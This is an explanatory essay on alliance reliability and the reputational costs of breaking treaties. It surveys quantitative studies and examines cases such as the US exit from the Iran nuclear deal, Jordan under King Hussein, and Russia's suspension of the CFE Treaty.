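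Whether a state has breached a treaty can depend on the treaty's exact terms. Under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, the United States had promised to defend its partners only against communist aggression. It therefore had no obligation to Pakistan under that treaty when Pakistan fought India in 1971, although it did have one under a separate 1959 agreement.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later applied the same approach to a longer period, ending in 2003, and found a much lower rate. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts in their data before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Combining those counts with the published percentages gives the last two rows of the table.

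| Estimate | Period | Promises covered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Several types, including neutrality | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several types, including neutrality | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence pacts | 61% (36 of 59) |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% (6 of 43) |

Defence pacts lower the compliance figures because fighting is harder than staying out of a war. But that doesn't explain why compliance with defence pacts fell from 61 to 14 per cent.

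Storm's main explanation is that wars after 1945 tested an unusual set of alliances. Before 1945, 53 per cent of active defence alliances faced a war that triggered them. Afterwards only 19 per cent did, although there were many more alliances. Attackers avoid alliances they expect to hold, so wars mostly test alliances that already look doubtful. NATO hardly figures in the data. Its members invoked their defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the researchers counted only wars between states.

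Promises also became vaguer while the standard for keeping them stayed strict. Most American bilateral alliance treaties only commit each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having fought only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered 100 battle deaths. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, American warships escorted supply convoys towards them, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count this as a broken promise. By their standard, the United States kept none of its five commitments that were triggered between 1945 and 2003. The 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador triggered two of the five. Both countries were American allies, so the United States could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

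*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a newer study, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but traces the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. The 14 per cent is therefore a poor guide to whether a present-day ally would fight, though it does show that many governments have stayed out of an ally's war and accepted the consequences.

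States tend to abandon their allies when the conditions behind the alliance have changed. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) summarises research by Leeds and Savun on two-country alliances between 1816 and 1989, which found that a shift in a member's military power raised the risk of an opportunistic breach by 152 per cent and a new alliance with an outsider raised it by 128 per cent. Leeds also found, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their commitments. Location may partly explain the finding on democracies. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look reliable because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where their allies seldom call on them.

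### What reneging cost

In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) studied what happened to governments after they broke alliances. He used pairs of states and measured reputation by whether leaders had upheld earlier alliances when they had the opportunity. Leaders who had broken them were less likely to form new ones. Their record also affected their later disputes, which makes sense if a rival has less to fear from a country whose allies doubt it. Gibler treated reputation as belonging to the leader, though others treat it as belonging to the state.

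Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, based their measure on each state's history as an ally, giving violations less weight as time passed. They too found that governments looking for partners consider past reliability, along with more immediate concerns.

Neither study distinguishes a breach in a general collapse from a breach in calm times. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that observers should, because shared circumstances may explain a breach when many states are breaking alliances at once. They therefore gave each violator an unreliability score that rises steeply for a breach when few other states are breaking alliances, and only a little when many are.

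The score is meant to capture only what a violation adds to existing beliefs about a state's reliability, so a breach that most people would consider worse can add fewer points. According to the online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters*, France's fourth violation added 57 points in 1966, the year it pulled out of NATO's integrated military command. Germany's fourth added 8 in 1941, the year it invaded the Soviet Union in spite of their non-aggression pact, because by then nobody had much faith left in Germany's promises. Scores for a single violation also vary widely: Malta's only violation, in 1987, gave it a score of 81, while Mali's, in 1960, gave it a score of 6.

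The score did predict who found new allies. LeVeck and Narang used 4,794 observations, each covering one state in one year, and allowed for power, democracy, region and existing alliances. Each extra point on the score lowered the logarithm of the odds of gaining an alliance that year by about 0.01. Moving from Mali's score to Malta's, a difference of 75 points, would multiply the odds by

e^(−0.01 × 75) ≈ 0.47,

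or roughly halve them. The appendix rounds the 0.01, so the true multiplier could lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7. A plain count of past violations predicted new alliances much less well, which supports the argument about context.

After a single violation, a state's chance of forming a new alliance fell immediately, then recovered over about fifteen years. These estimates are not very robust. In an analysis that also controlled for outside threats, using a smaller sample of 2,217 observations, the effect was weaker, and in one version it was indistinguishable from zero.

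Kimball and Alatassi doubt that violators suffer much. They took 60 states with alliances that had ended before 1950 and checked which ones formed new alliances afterwards. Of the 18 states responsible for a violation, 17 did, compared with 31 of the 42 that had kept their word. This shows that violators can find new allies, but Gibler claimed only that they find them less easily. With more than half a century to look, almost any state that wants an ally will find one. The word "betrayal" can also mislead, because most violators had not left a partner to face an invasion alone. Only 15 of the 66 violated alliances in the data broke down during a war.

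States that break agreements may get worse terms in later ones. Narang and LeVeck's *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) describes a 2012 study in which Michaela Mattes found that partners of previously unreliable states wrote more precise obligations, tied the alliance to other issues and created more joint military institutions. Washington did something similar in the 1980s when it asked for stricter verification of a chemical weapons ban. But in a survey of South Koreans reported in *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo found that an unreliable partner made people want less military integration. A joint command makes it harder for an ally to abandon a country, but it also makes the country more dependent on that ally. Either reaction would be a penalty for a bad reputation, so researchers need to say beforehand which one they expect. Otherwise they are open to Brewster's complaint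 that the theory fits every outcome.

Narang and LeVeck studied how governments spread the risk of being abandoned, using alliances from 1919 to 2001. They found that unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances with several members, and that countries with an unreliable partner in a two-country alliance signed more two-country alliances as insurance. Suppose each ally has a 0.6 probability of coming to a country's aid. A country that relies on one ally will fight alone 40 per cent of the time. With three such allies, deciding independently, the figure falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. The same war may well frighten all three, so the real protection is smaller. Still, diversification lets other states go on dealing with a known violator, which reduces what the violator loses.

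### The sceptics

Other scholars doubt that governments judge one another by past conduct. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argues that they judge each commitment separately. In his theory, observers attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. They welcome a rival's backing down, so they attribute it to the situation and do not count on the rival backing down next time. A state therefore gains little by fighting over something unimportant to protect its reputation.

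Daryl Press reaches a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American officials in the Cold War predicted what their opponents would do, and found no sign that they relied on whether those opponents had backed down before. They looked at current military power and what was at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that this contrast is misleading because past actions shape beliefs about interests. If a state lets an ally lose a province without a fight, others may conclude that it does not care much about that region. An adviser who then writes that "its interests there are weak" is relying on the state's record without mentioning it. They also argue that studying only what happens inside crises misses much of the effect, because a strong reputation helps a state mostly by discouraging challenges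 before a crisis begins. In their statistical tests, a state's past conduct was closely connected to whether it faced new disputes. In *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, they also cite the alliance research, noting that countries that keep their word attract more partners and get better terms.

The reply is persuasive on its own subject but, like Mercer's and Press's work, it is mainly about reputation for resolve. Germany in 1941 had a strong reputation for willingness to fight but a very poor one for keeping treaties. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), criticise the field for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation.

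Press's evidence in particular does little to rule out a reputation for compliance, because it comes from crises. Officials in a crisis have days to guess whether an enemy will fight, and they can judge by its military strength. Those negotiating a treaty have months, and they can learn little from troop numbers about whether the other side will still honour it in ten years. Mercer's theory even predicts that betrayal should damage a state's reputation, since an abandoned partner dislikes what its ally did and will tend to blame the ally's character.

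### Why the price of betrayal is hard to measure

States prefer to ally with partners they already trust. A state that nobody trusts gets no allies, so it has no record of breaking alliances.

Comparing states that betrayed an ally with all other states can hide the damage betrayal does, because the other states include distrusted ones that had no ally to betray. In a hypothetical group of 200 states, 100 are trusted and have allies, and 100 are distrusted and have none. Over the next ten years, a trusted state has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a new ally and a distrusted one has a 10 per cent chance. If 20 of the trusted states betray a partner and this halves their chance to 30 per cent, six of them will gain a new ally. So will 58 of the 180 states that betrayed no one, or 32 per cent, made up of 48 of the 80 trusted states and 10 of the 100 distrusted ones. A researcher who compared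 30 per cent with 32 would conclude that betrayal barely affects a state's chance of gaining an ally, even though it halved that chance for each state that betrayed a partner.

Leaving out the states without allies removes that error but may introduce the opposite one. Suppose other governments had begun to doubt the 20 before they broke their word, and their chance had already fallen to 40 per cent. If betrayal then lowers it to 30 per cent, the true drop is 10 percentage points, but comparing them with the loyal states, at 60 per cent, makes it look like 30. The research on changed terms also has a gap, because a government that refuses to deal with a violator leaves no treaty, so Mattes could study only the conditions set by partners still willing to sign.

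### When survival is at stake

LeVeck and Narang's results suggest that the penalty for a breach is smallest when many states are breaking their alliances at once. The scores in their study rose slowly in Europe between 1938 and 1941, when governments were abandoning agreements out of fear for their existence. This fits Guzman's view that an expected breach does little harm to a state's reputation, at least among governments that were not relying on the promise.

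Even the full penalty looks small compared with a war. Suppose a state has a 6 per cent chance of gaining a new ally in any year, a breach halves that chance, and the chance then recovers evenly over fifteen years. On average the state loses 0.03 × 15 ÷ 2, or a little under a quarter of one alliance. If a government expects to lose its capital city by honouring its promise, this penalty is unlikely to deter it from breaking the promise.

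The wider danger Blandford describes, that rivals will arm and ally against the violator, depends on the kind of breach. A state gives its neighbours a reason to do this when it attacks a treaty partner or secretly builds a forbidden weapon. Staying out of an ally's war disappoints people but creates no new threat. Cheating on arms control could therefore harm a state more than deserting an ally would, provided that its neighbours find out in time to respond.

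Power also offsets the penalty. LeVeck and Narang estimate that being a major power multiplied a state's odds of gaining an alliance by at least four, while the 75-point difference between Mali's record and Malta's halved them. Other things being equal, a major power with Malta's bad record would still have had about twice the odds of a smaller state with Mali's.

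## Whether the reputation belongs to the state, the regime or the leader: the United States across presidents

Alliance researchers disagree about whether breaking an agreement damages the reputation of the leader or of the state. The distinction matters little in a country where one person rules for decades. In the United States, where the presidency has changed parties repeatedly since 2001, it affects how long the damage lasts and whether the president responsible is still in office to suffer from it.

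### Why a government may discount its country's name

Brewster points out that governments look less far ahead than the long-lived state in Guzman's model because they expect to leave office. Suppose that a breach, once discovered, loses a country 1 unit of cooperation with other states every year forever. At a discount factor of 0.8, that loss is worth 5 when the breach is discovered, slightly more than the 4.4 needed to prevent cheating in the earlier example. But a government that expects only two more years in power will count just 1 + 0.8, or 1.8. If it expects to leave office before anyone discovers the breach, it will count none of the loss. The same reasoning weakens reciprocity, because a later government will also bear the effects of the partner's matching breach.

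A government's concern for reputation also varies over time. Brewster suggests that an American president may care more about it in the first year than in a re-election year. Loyalty to a party makes leaders plan only somewhat further ahead, since parties have to win elections too. Historians cannot tell how far ahead a leader was planning from how long he stayed in office. Gerhard Schröder was German chancellor from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose in 2002, and he may have expected to as well. A dictator may plan decades ahead when his support is solid but only a few weeks ahead during an uprising.

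Brewster also argues that if other governments expect a new administration to behave differently, they will give less weight to what the old one did. Her example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay under George W. Bush, which many commentators thought had damaged the American reputation for keeping the Geneva Conventions. If observers blamed the Bush administration's own views, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters for supporting such policies, repairing it would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents so much freedom in wartime, it might take a constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

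If observers judge a country by its constitution and long history, its reputation outlasts every government, but no single government can change it much. A government then gains little by complying and loses little by cheating. Brewster concludes that such a reputation probably indicates compliance rather than causing it. Concern for reputation should therefore restrain a leader most when observers judge the country largely by that leader's own conduct and the leader expects to stay in office for a long time.

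### Punishing the leader and not the country

Brewster argues that a change of government weakens reputation because it lets a country start again. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, argue that this fresh start can strengthen compliance. If other states refuse to cooperate only while the leader who broke an agreement remains in power, citizens can restore cooperation by removing that leader. In July 1999, for example, the month after the Kosovo war ended, NATO's commander said that Yugoslavia was unlikely to receive the reconstruction aid it needed while Slobodan Milošević was president.

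The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a state gets 4 if it cheats a partner that complies, 3 if both comply, 2 if both cheat, and 1 if it complies and is cheated. If a breach permanently ends cooperation with the whole country, a state will comply only if its discount factor is at least (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 0.5.

Now suppose that the punishment ends when the leader goes. Citizens who replace a cheating leader gain 1 in every later period, because cooperation resumes. They will do so if removing the leader costs them no more than

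δ(3 − 2) / (1 − δ),

which is 4 when δ = 0.8. The leader also values holding office, at Ψ per period. Cheating brings the leader an extra 1 now but loses Ψ in every later period, so the leader complies if

Ψδ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 / (1 + Ψ).

If office is worth 10 per period, δ need only be about 0.09. Even a very impatient leader would comply.

A threat to withhold cooperation until a leader is replaced is easier to believe than a threat to punish a country permanently, because the victim has reasons to call off permanent punishment. Voters may remove a leader for a breach they wanted, since they can keep the profit from cheating and regain cooperation under a new leader. A leader who foresees this will refuse to cheat even when cheating would be popular.

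The model has demanding conditions. Both leaders must be easy to remove, and if either is not, the required discount factor returns to 0.5. An American agreement with Iran, China or Russia would therefore gain nothing from this kind of punishment. According to a related Hoover Institution essay, citizens must also know that the penalty will end with the leader. The threat of losing office means little to a second-term American president, who has to leave anyway. McGillivray and Smith assume for convenience that a leader who loses office never returns, but Donald Trump lost the 2020 election and regained the presidency in January 2025.

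### What the experiments found

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether people attach a reputation to a country or to its leader. In August 2014 they gave 1,804 people in the United States a short description of a territorial dispute between countries A and B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether it still had the same leader, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and how strong A was. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down.

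A record of standing firm raised participants' average estimate of the chance that country A would do so again from 35 to 80 per cent. Much of this effect remained after a change of leader, so participants were partly judging the country. The effect was larger when the leader stayed the same, by 16 percentage points if the leader had very little control over foreign policy and by 24 if the leader had complete control.

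Their second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. Past firmness raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 per cent. Less of this effect depended on having the same leader than in the first experiment, only 5 points for a weak leader and 11 for a powerful one. Renshon and colleagues conclude that people attach a reputation to whoever makes the decisions. American presidents have wide freedom in national security, so a new president should change foreign opinion more on security than on matters where Congress or the courts have more control.

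Danielle Lupton's book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) looks at how new leaders acquire reputations. According to Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, she combines survey experiments with a study of how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev judged two American presidents. He soon came to see Dwight Eisenhower as resolute. John F. Kennedy talked tough but hesitated during the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he had to respond firmly several times to change Khrushchev's mind. First impressions of a leader matter a great deal, but the state's own reputation also affects how a new leader is seen. In the experiment reported in the chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, the state's reputation and how much the state had at stake were the only two background factors that consistently affected opinions of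 a new leader.

Kathleen Powers, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that Lupton let participants choose what to read. Nearly 87 per cent looked at the leader's first statements, but only 60 per cent looked at the leader's behaviour in the second stage and 45 per cent in the third. The results on behaviour therefore describe participants who chose to read about it. Many others relied on their first impression, as busy officials may also do.

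Observers may also learn from what leaders do at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus tested this in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (2023). In June 2021 they asked 1,878 people to judge whether various leaders of an invented country, each with a randomly assigned record, would use force against an American blockade.

| What the leader had done | Rise in share expecting the leader to use force (percentage points) |
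|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 |
| Violently repressed protests | 24 |
| Took power in a coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise on health reform | 7 |

The first two effects were too close to tell apart statistically. In a smaller follow-up (486 participants) about a future Chinese leader, repression still had a large effect, though smaller than that of an earlier crisis.

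All these studies concern reputation for resolve, which a leader may improve by breaking an agreement. As Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler note in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, recent work has brought scholars closer to agreeing that reputation matters, but still contains little about the psychology of the people who judge it. The experiments make it plausible that foreigners judge presidents and the United States separately, but they can't show how foreigners combine the two judgements when deciding whether America will keep its word.

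### Commitments made, dropped and resumed

American policy since 2001 offers a rough test, because several presidents reversed what their predecessors had agreed.

| Commitment | Made | Dropped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | Signed under Clinton, 1998 | Bush, 2001 | Obama did not revive it |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | Signed under Clinton, 2000 | Bush, 2002 | Obama did not join |
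| Iran nuclear deal | Obama, 2015 | Trump, 2018 | Biden tried to restore it and failed |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | Obama, 2016 | Trump, effective 2020 | Biden rejoined in 2021; Trump left again, effective January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | Truman, 1948 | Trump gave notice, 2020 | Biden cancelled the notice in 2021; Trump left, effective January 2026 |

Not all of these reversals were breaches. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol or the court's statute, and it left the Paris Agreement by the procedure the agreement provides. But other governments could learn something from each reversal about how long an American commitment was likely to last.

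Presidents found it easiest to resume commitments they could make alone. Joe Biden started the return to the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again within a month. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote, but a successor who wants a new treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes. The damage from a withdrawal can therefore outlast the president who ordered it, even if the next president disagrees with the decision.

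Other countries accepted the American return to the Paris Agreement without asking for special guarantees, but this does not show that they expected the United States to stay. They had little reason to ask, because they wanted a large polluter back and did not have to give up anything they would need if it left again. This fits Brewster's earlier argument that excluding a violator from a climate treaty would hurt the countries that excluded it.

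One important commitment survived a change of party. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban that American forces would leave Afghanistan by May 2021. Biden missed the date but carried out the withdrawal that August. He said he might have negotiated different terms, but that it was "an agreement made by the United States government, and that means something". He was treating the promise as the country's rather than Trump's. Biden had long wanted to leave Afghanistan, though, and he warned that the Taliban would resume attacks on American troops if they stayed. Reciprocity and his own preferences would probably have led him to withdraw even if he had not been concerned about the country's reputation.

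### The exit from the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 is the most useful case, because Iran had to give up something valuable early. Under the agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

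The Obama administration described the deal as a set of political commitments, not a treaty. When a congressman asked in July 2015 why it was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said that the Senate could no longer pass treaties. By Guzman's reasoning, the less formal promise put less of the American reputation at risk, which should have made it less credible.

Iran also had a clear warning that a later president might abandon the deal. In March 2015, before negotiations ended, 47 of the 54 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump attacked the deal throughout his 2016 campaign. After taking office, he left it in place for more than a year, and his administration twice certified to Congress that Iran was complying.

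On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear deal with Iran. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The deal did not allow a party to withdraw by giving notice, so when the United States reimposed the sanctions it had promised to lift, it defected from an agreement that Iran was keeping.

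Iran at first kept to the limits while the European parties tried to preserve its trade. But large European companies left Iran to protect their business in America. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would reduce its compliance in stages, and that July it exceeded the limits on the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment. It said it would reverse these steps if the other parties restored the promised benefits. Iran's reciprocity, which came after about a year, did not bring the United States back into the agreement.

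Biden took office in January 2021 promising to return to the nuclear deal if Iran did. If Iran had blamed only Trump for the American withdrawal, its trust should have recovered then. Talks began in Vienna in April, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again. American officials answered that Biden could not bind his successors.

The guarantee mattered because Iran would again have to give up its centrifuges and uranium first. Suppose that a ten-year deal was worth 2 a year to Iran, or 20 in all, and that giving up the equipment would cost it 15. If the United States was certain to stay, Iran would gain 5. Now suppose that Iran trusted Biden for his remaining three years but thought there was an even chance that the next president would leave. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit would be

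(3 × 2) + 0.5 × (7 × 2) = 13,

which is less than 15. Iran would refuse, although both governments at the table meant to keep the deal.

Iranian negotiators also looked for substitutes for a legal promise. They asked to store advanced centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, and wanted protection for foreign companies if American sanctions returned. In the example, if storing the machines reduced Iran's loss from 15 to 10, the deal would be worth accepting even with the risk of another exit. Such terms reduce what a state loses if its partner proves unreliable, but they do not make the partner more reliable.

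The talks had failed by the end of 2022. Besides the guarantee, the two sides disagreed about the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and about an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran may also have used the demand partly for bargaining. It would have liked to keep its centrifuges even if it had trusted every future president, since they would let it build a bomb sooner. Its requests are therefore good evidence that the 2018 exit made an agreement harder to reach, but not that the exit prevented one.

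### A person, a party or a constitution

Iran's leaders drew different lessons from the American exit from the nuclear deal. After the 2020 election, President Hassan Rouhani said that the next American administration had a chance to make up for past mistakes. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said on election day that the result would not change Iran's policy. Rouhani put much of the blame on Trump's administration, while Khamenei treated hostility as a settled feature of the United States. Powers notes that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe about an adversary. Khamenei had distrusted the United States for decades, so the exit fit easily with what he already believed. Rouhani, whose government had negotiated the deal, had his own reasons for wanting to think it could be saved.

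Iran's demand for a guarantee is easier to explain if Iran had drawn a lesson about the Republican Party rather than about Trump alone, unless it already expected him to return. The senators' letter came three months before Trump announced his candidacy, so opposition to the deal clearly did not depend on him. An Iranian official who expected that Republicans would eventually win the presidency again had reason to want protection from them.

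Iran's requests for guarantees from Congress also suggest that it saw the problem as one of presidential power under the constitution. In February 2022 the foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee, and suggested that Congress make a political statement of commitment. A large majority of Iran's parliament also called for guarantees from Congress. But the effects of the constitution and of party are hard to separate, because a president's freedom to leave the deal is dangerous only if some future president will want to use it. To separate them, one would need to know whether Iran would have asked for the same guarantee if both parties had supported the deal.

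Guzman's theory also suggests that the exit should have changed opinions of Trump very little, because he had said he would do it. Observers could learn more about how little constrained him, since he left even though his secretaries of state and defence had argued for staying and the European allies had lobbied him. That was a reason to expect less from any American promise that depends on a president's decision, whoever the president is.

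The consequences for other negotiations are less clear. North Korea had every reason to notice Trump's exit from the Iran deal, but its leader, Kim Jong Un, still met him in Singapore five weeks later. Kim vaguely promised to work towards denuclearisation and did not agree to hand over any weapons. North Korea had wanted to proceed in stages long before 2018, so its caution can't be put down to the exit.

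In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Khamenei said that negotiating with the United States would not be wise and cited the nuclear deal that Trump had left in his first term. By April Iran was holding indirect talks with Trump's envoy, and its officials again wanted assurances against another exit. Under McGillivray and Smith's strategy, Iran would have cooperated with Biden and refused Trump, but it bargained with both and asked both for guarantees. Sanctions and the threat of attack gave it strong reasons to talk to whoever was president. The talks broke off in June, when Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later.

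### King Hussein of Jordan

Observers find it harder to separate a leader's record from the state's when one person has ruled for a long time. King Hussein ruled Jordan from the early 1950s until his death in February 1999. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, he refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, and the Gulf states cut off economic support. McGillivray and Smith report that the Gulf states offered aid and trade again soon after he died, although his son Abdullah made few if any large changes in policy. They conclude that the Gulf states had been punishing the king and not the country.

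There are other explanations. Hussein had begun to distance himself from Iraq some years before, and Saudi Arabia had already started to improve relations with him. Jordan's neighbours may also have feared that a young king without money would lose control of the country. Still, the speed of the change after Hussein's death suggests that part of the quarrel had been personal.

By Brewster's reasoning, a secure long-serving ruler has more reason than an American president to protect his reputation, because he will probably still be in power when the penalty comes and cannot blame a predecessor. But if he breaks his word anyway, his citizens have no easy way to replace him, so the quarrel may last as long as he does. Jordan, for example, went without most of its Gulf aid for about eight years. Iran could tell in advance that Biden's promise might lapse in January 2025. A government dealing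 with a long-serving ruler may face no such date, but it has less evidence about how the successor will behave. Lupton has suggested, according to Debs and colleagues, that a leader's reputation may become the state's more quickly in dictatorships where one person holds most of the power. If so, a successor may inherit the old ruler's bad reputation, although Jordan's King Abdullah apparently inherited little of his father's.

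## The CFE and Open Skies treaties: how to answer one violator among many parties

When the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits, which also harmed Britain, France and Germany, although they had stayed in. In any treaty with many parties, retaliation against one can harm the others in this way.

Governments faced this problem in two treaties on European security. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited heavy weapons, and the Treaty on Open Skies let members photograph one another's territory from the air. Russia stopped implementing the CFE Treaty in 2007 and began restricting Open Skies flights in 2010. The other parties mostly responded with narrow measures aimed only at Russia, often after years of delay. By the end of 2023, Russia had left both treaties and the United States had left Open Skies.

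### What the treaties did

In the 1980s the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had many more tanks, guns and troops in Europe than NATO, and NATO governments feared a surprise attack. The two alliances signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals, and lower ones for any single country (Witkowsky, Garnett and McCausland, *Salvaging the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty Regime*, 2010).

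| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Only the Soviet Union came near the single-country limits. Tighter limits applied in the centre of Europe, where each alliance could keep at most 7,500 of its tanks, and on the northern and southern flanks, which included parts of Russia. A state could move weapons away from the centre but not towards it. The parties exchanged data on their forces every year and accepted inspections to check that data.

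According to NATO (2006), the parties had destroyed or otherwise given up about 60,000 pieces of equipment since 1992. Watson (2020) gives later totals of more than 70,000 weapons destroyed and more than 5,000 inspections. By 2006 the parties together had fewer than 25,000 tanks, although the treaty allowed them 40,000.

Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 parties. Davis describes its rules in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Each party had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights over its whole territory. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus jointly, and no other party had more than 12. A government could restrict a flight because of weather or safety, but could not declare any place off limits.

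The treaty's rules limited what the flights could reveal. Spitzer (2018) notes in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* that the rules restricted cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres and gave the host about a day's notice of the route. Satellites could often do as well or better, but most members had few or none, so the flights let them get images without asking a larger ally. By 2020 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights, or about 80 a year.

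### Two promises made in Istanbul

The CFE Treaty soon became outdated because the Warsaw Pact dissolved and many of its members joined NATO. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the limits on alliances with limits on each country. Russia also made political commitments there to withdraw forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia later ratified the adapted treaty, but the NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had met those commitments. They used ratification as leverage, much as Washington had used START in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

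The two sides disagreed about who had broken their promises. Russia said that NATO members had promised in Istanbul to ratify quickly. The National Interest's *Remember the CFE Treaty?* takes a view close to Moscow's, arguing that Russia had met most of the conditions. It reports Russia's argument that the 1,500 troops still in Moldova were guarding dangerous arms depots with international approval. Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* argues that Russia had been breaching the treaty for years by stationing forces in Moldova and Georgia without their consent, which the treaty forbids.

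On 14 July 2007 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty, with effect from 12 December. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) lists six reasons that Russia gave, including NATO's enlargement, American forces in Bulgaria and Romania, and the delay in ratifying the adapted treaty. Some commentators thought the real reason was an American plan for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Russia also stood to gain from the suspension itself, because it wanted to abolish the flank limits on its own territory, which Arms Control Today called its most important demand.

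Russia's legal case for suspending the CFE treaty was weaker than its political one. The treaty lets a party withdraw on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but does not mention suspension. Russia argued in 2008 that the right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. Several governments objected, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official record of notices under the treaty. The United States replied that neither the treaty nor customary law justified the suspension, and Britain reserved the right to treat it as a material breach.

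Hollis finds merit in both positions. Suspension damages a treaty less than withdrawal does, so a law meant to keep treaties stable might well allow it. But the Vienna Convention covers suspension and withdrawal in separate articles and nowhere indicates that a right to one includes a right to the other.

Because the allies denied that Russia could suspend the treaty, they had to regard it as fully in force, so they still owed Russia their data. A valid suspension would have released them from their duties towards Russia too, so if they had accepted the Russian argument, they could have stopped sending the data that December.

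### Four years of one-sided performance

The NATO members kept giving Russia their data and offering to receive Russian inspectors until November 2011. Russia had announced its breach five months in advance, so the members had no trouble detecting it, and the delay of almost four years came entirely from deciding how to respond.

The US State Department's *CFE/HLTF* (2009), a confidential cable that later leaked, instructed American delegates to a NATO meeting to call the one-sided arrangement unsustainable, but also to propose sending Russia the data once more, with a warning that it would be difficult to do so again. It named alliance unity as the top priority and said that no ally should act alone. Witkowsky and colleagues report that some officials in Washington and Europe wanted a new effort to rescue the treaty, while others thought it mattered less and less.

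The allies' delay considerably weakened the threat of retaliation. In a repeated game, a slow decision to respond helps a violator just as slow detection does, and Russia kept receiving the allies' data for almost four years without providing its own.

On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer send Russia data or notifications under the CFE Treaty, or accept Russian inspectors, as long as Russia did not meet its own obligations. Other NATO members made similar announcements that month. Georgia joined them on 29 November, and Moldova followed in December after some hesitation.

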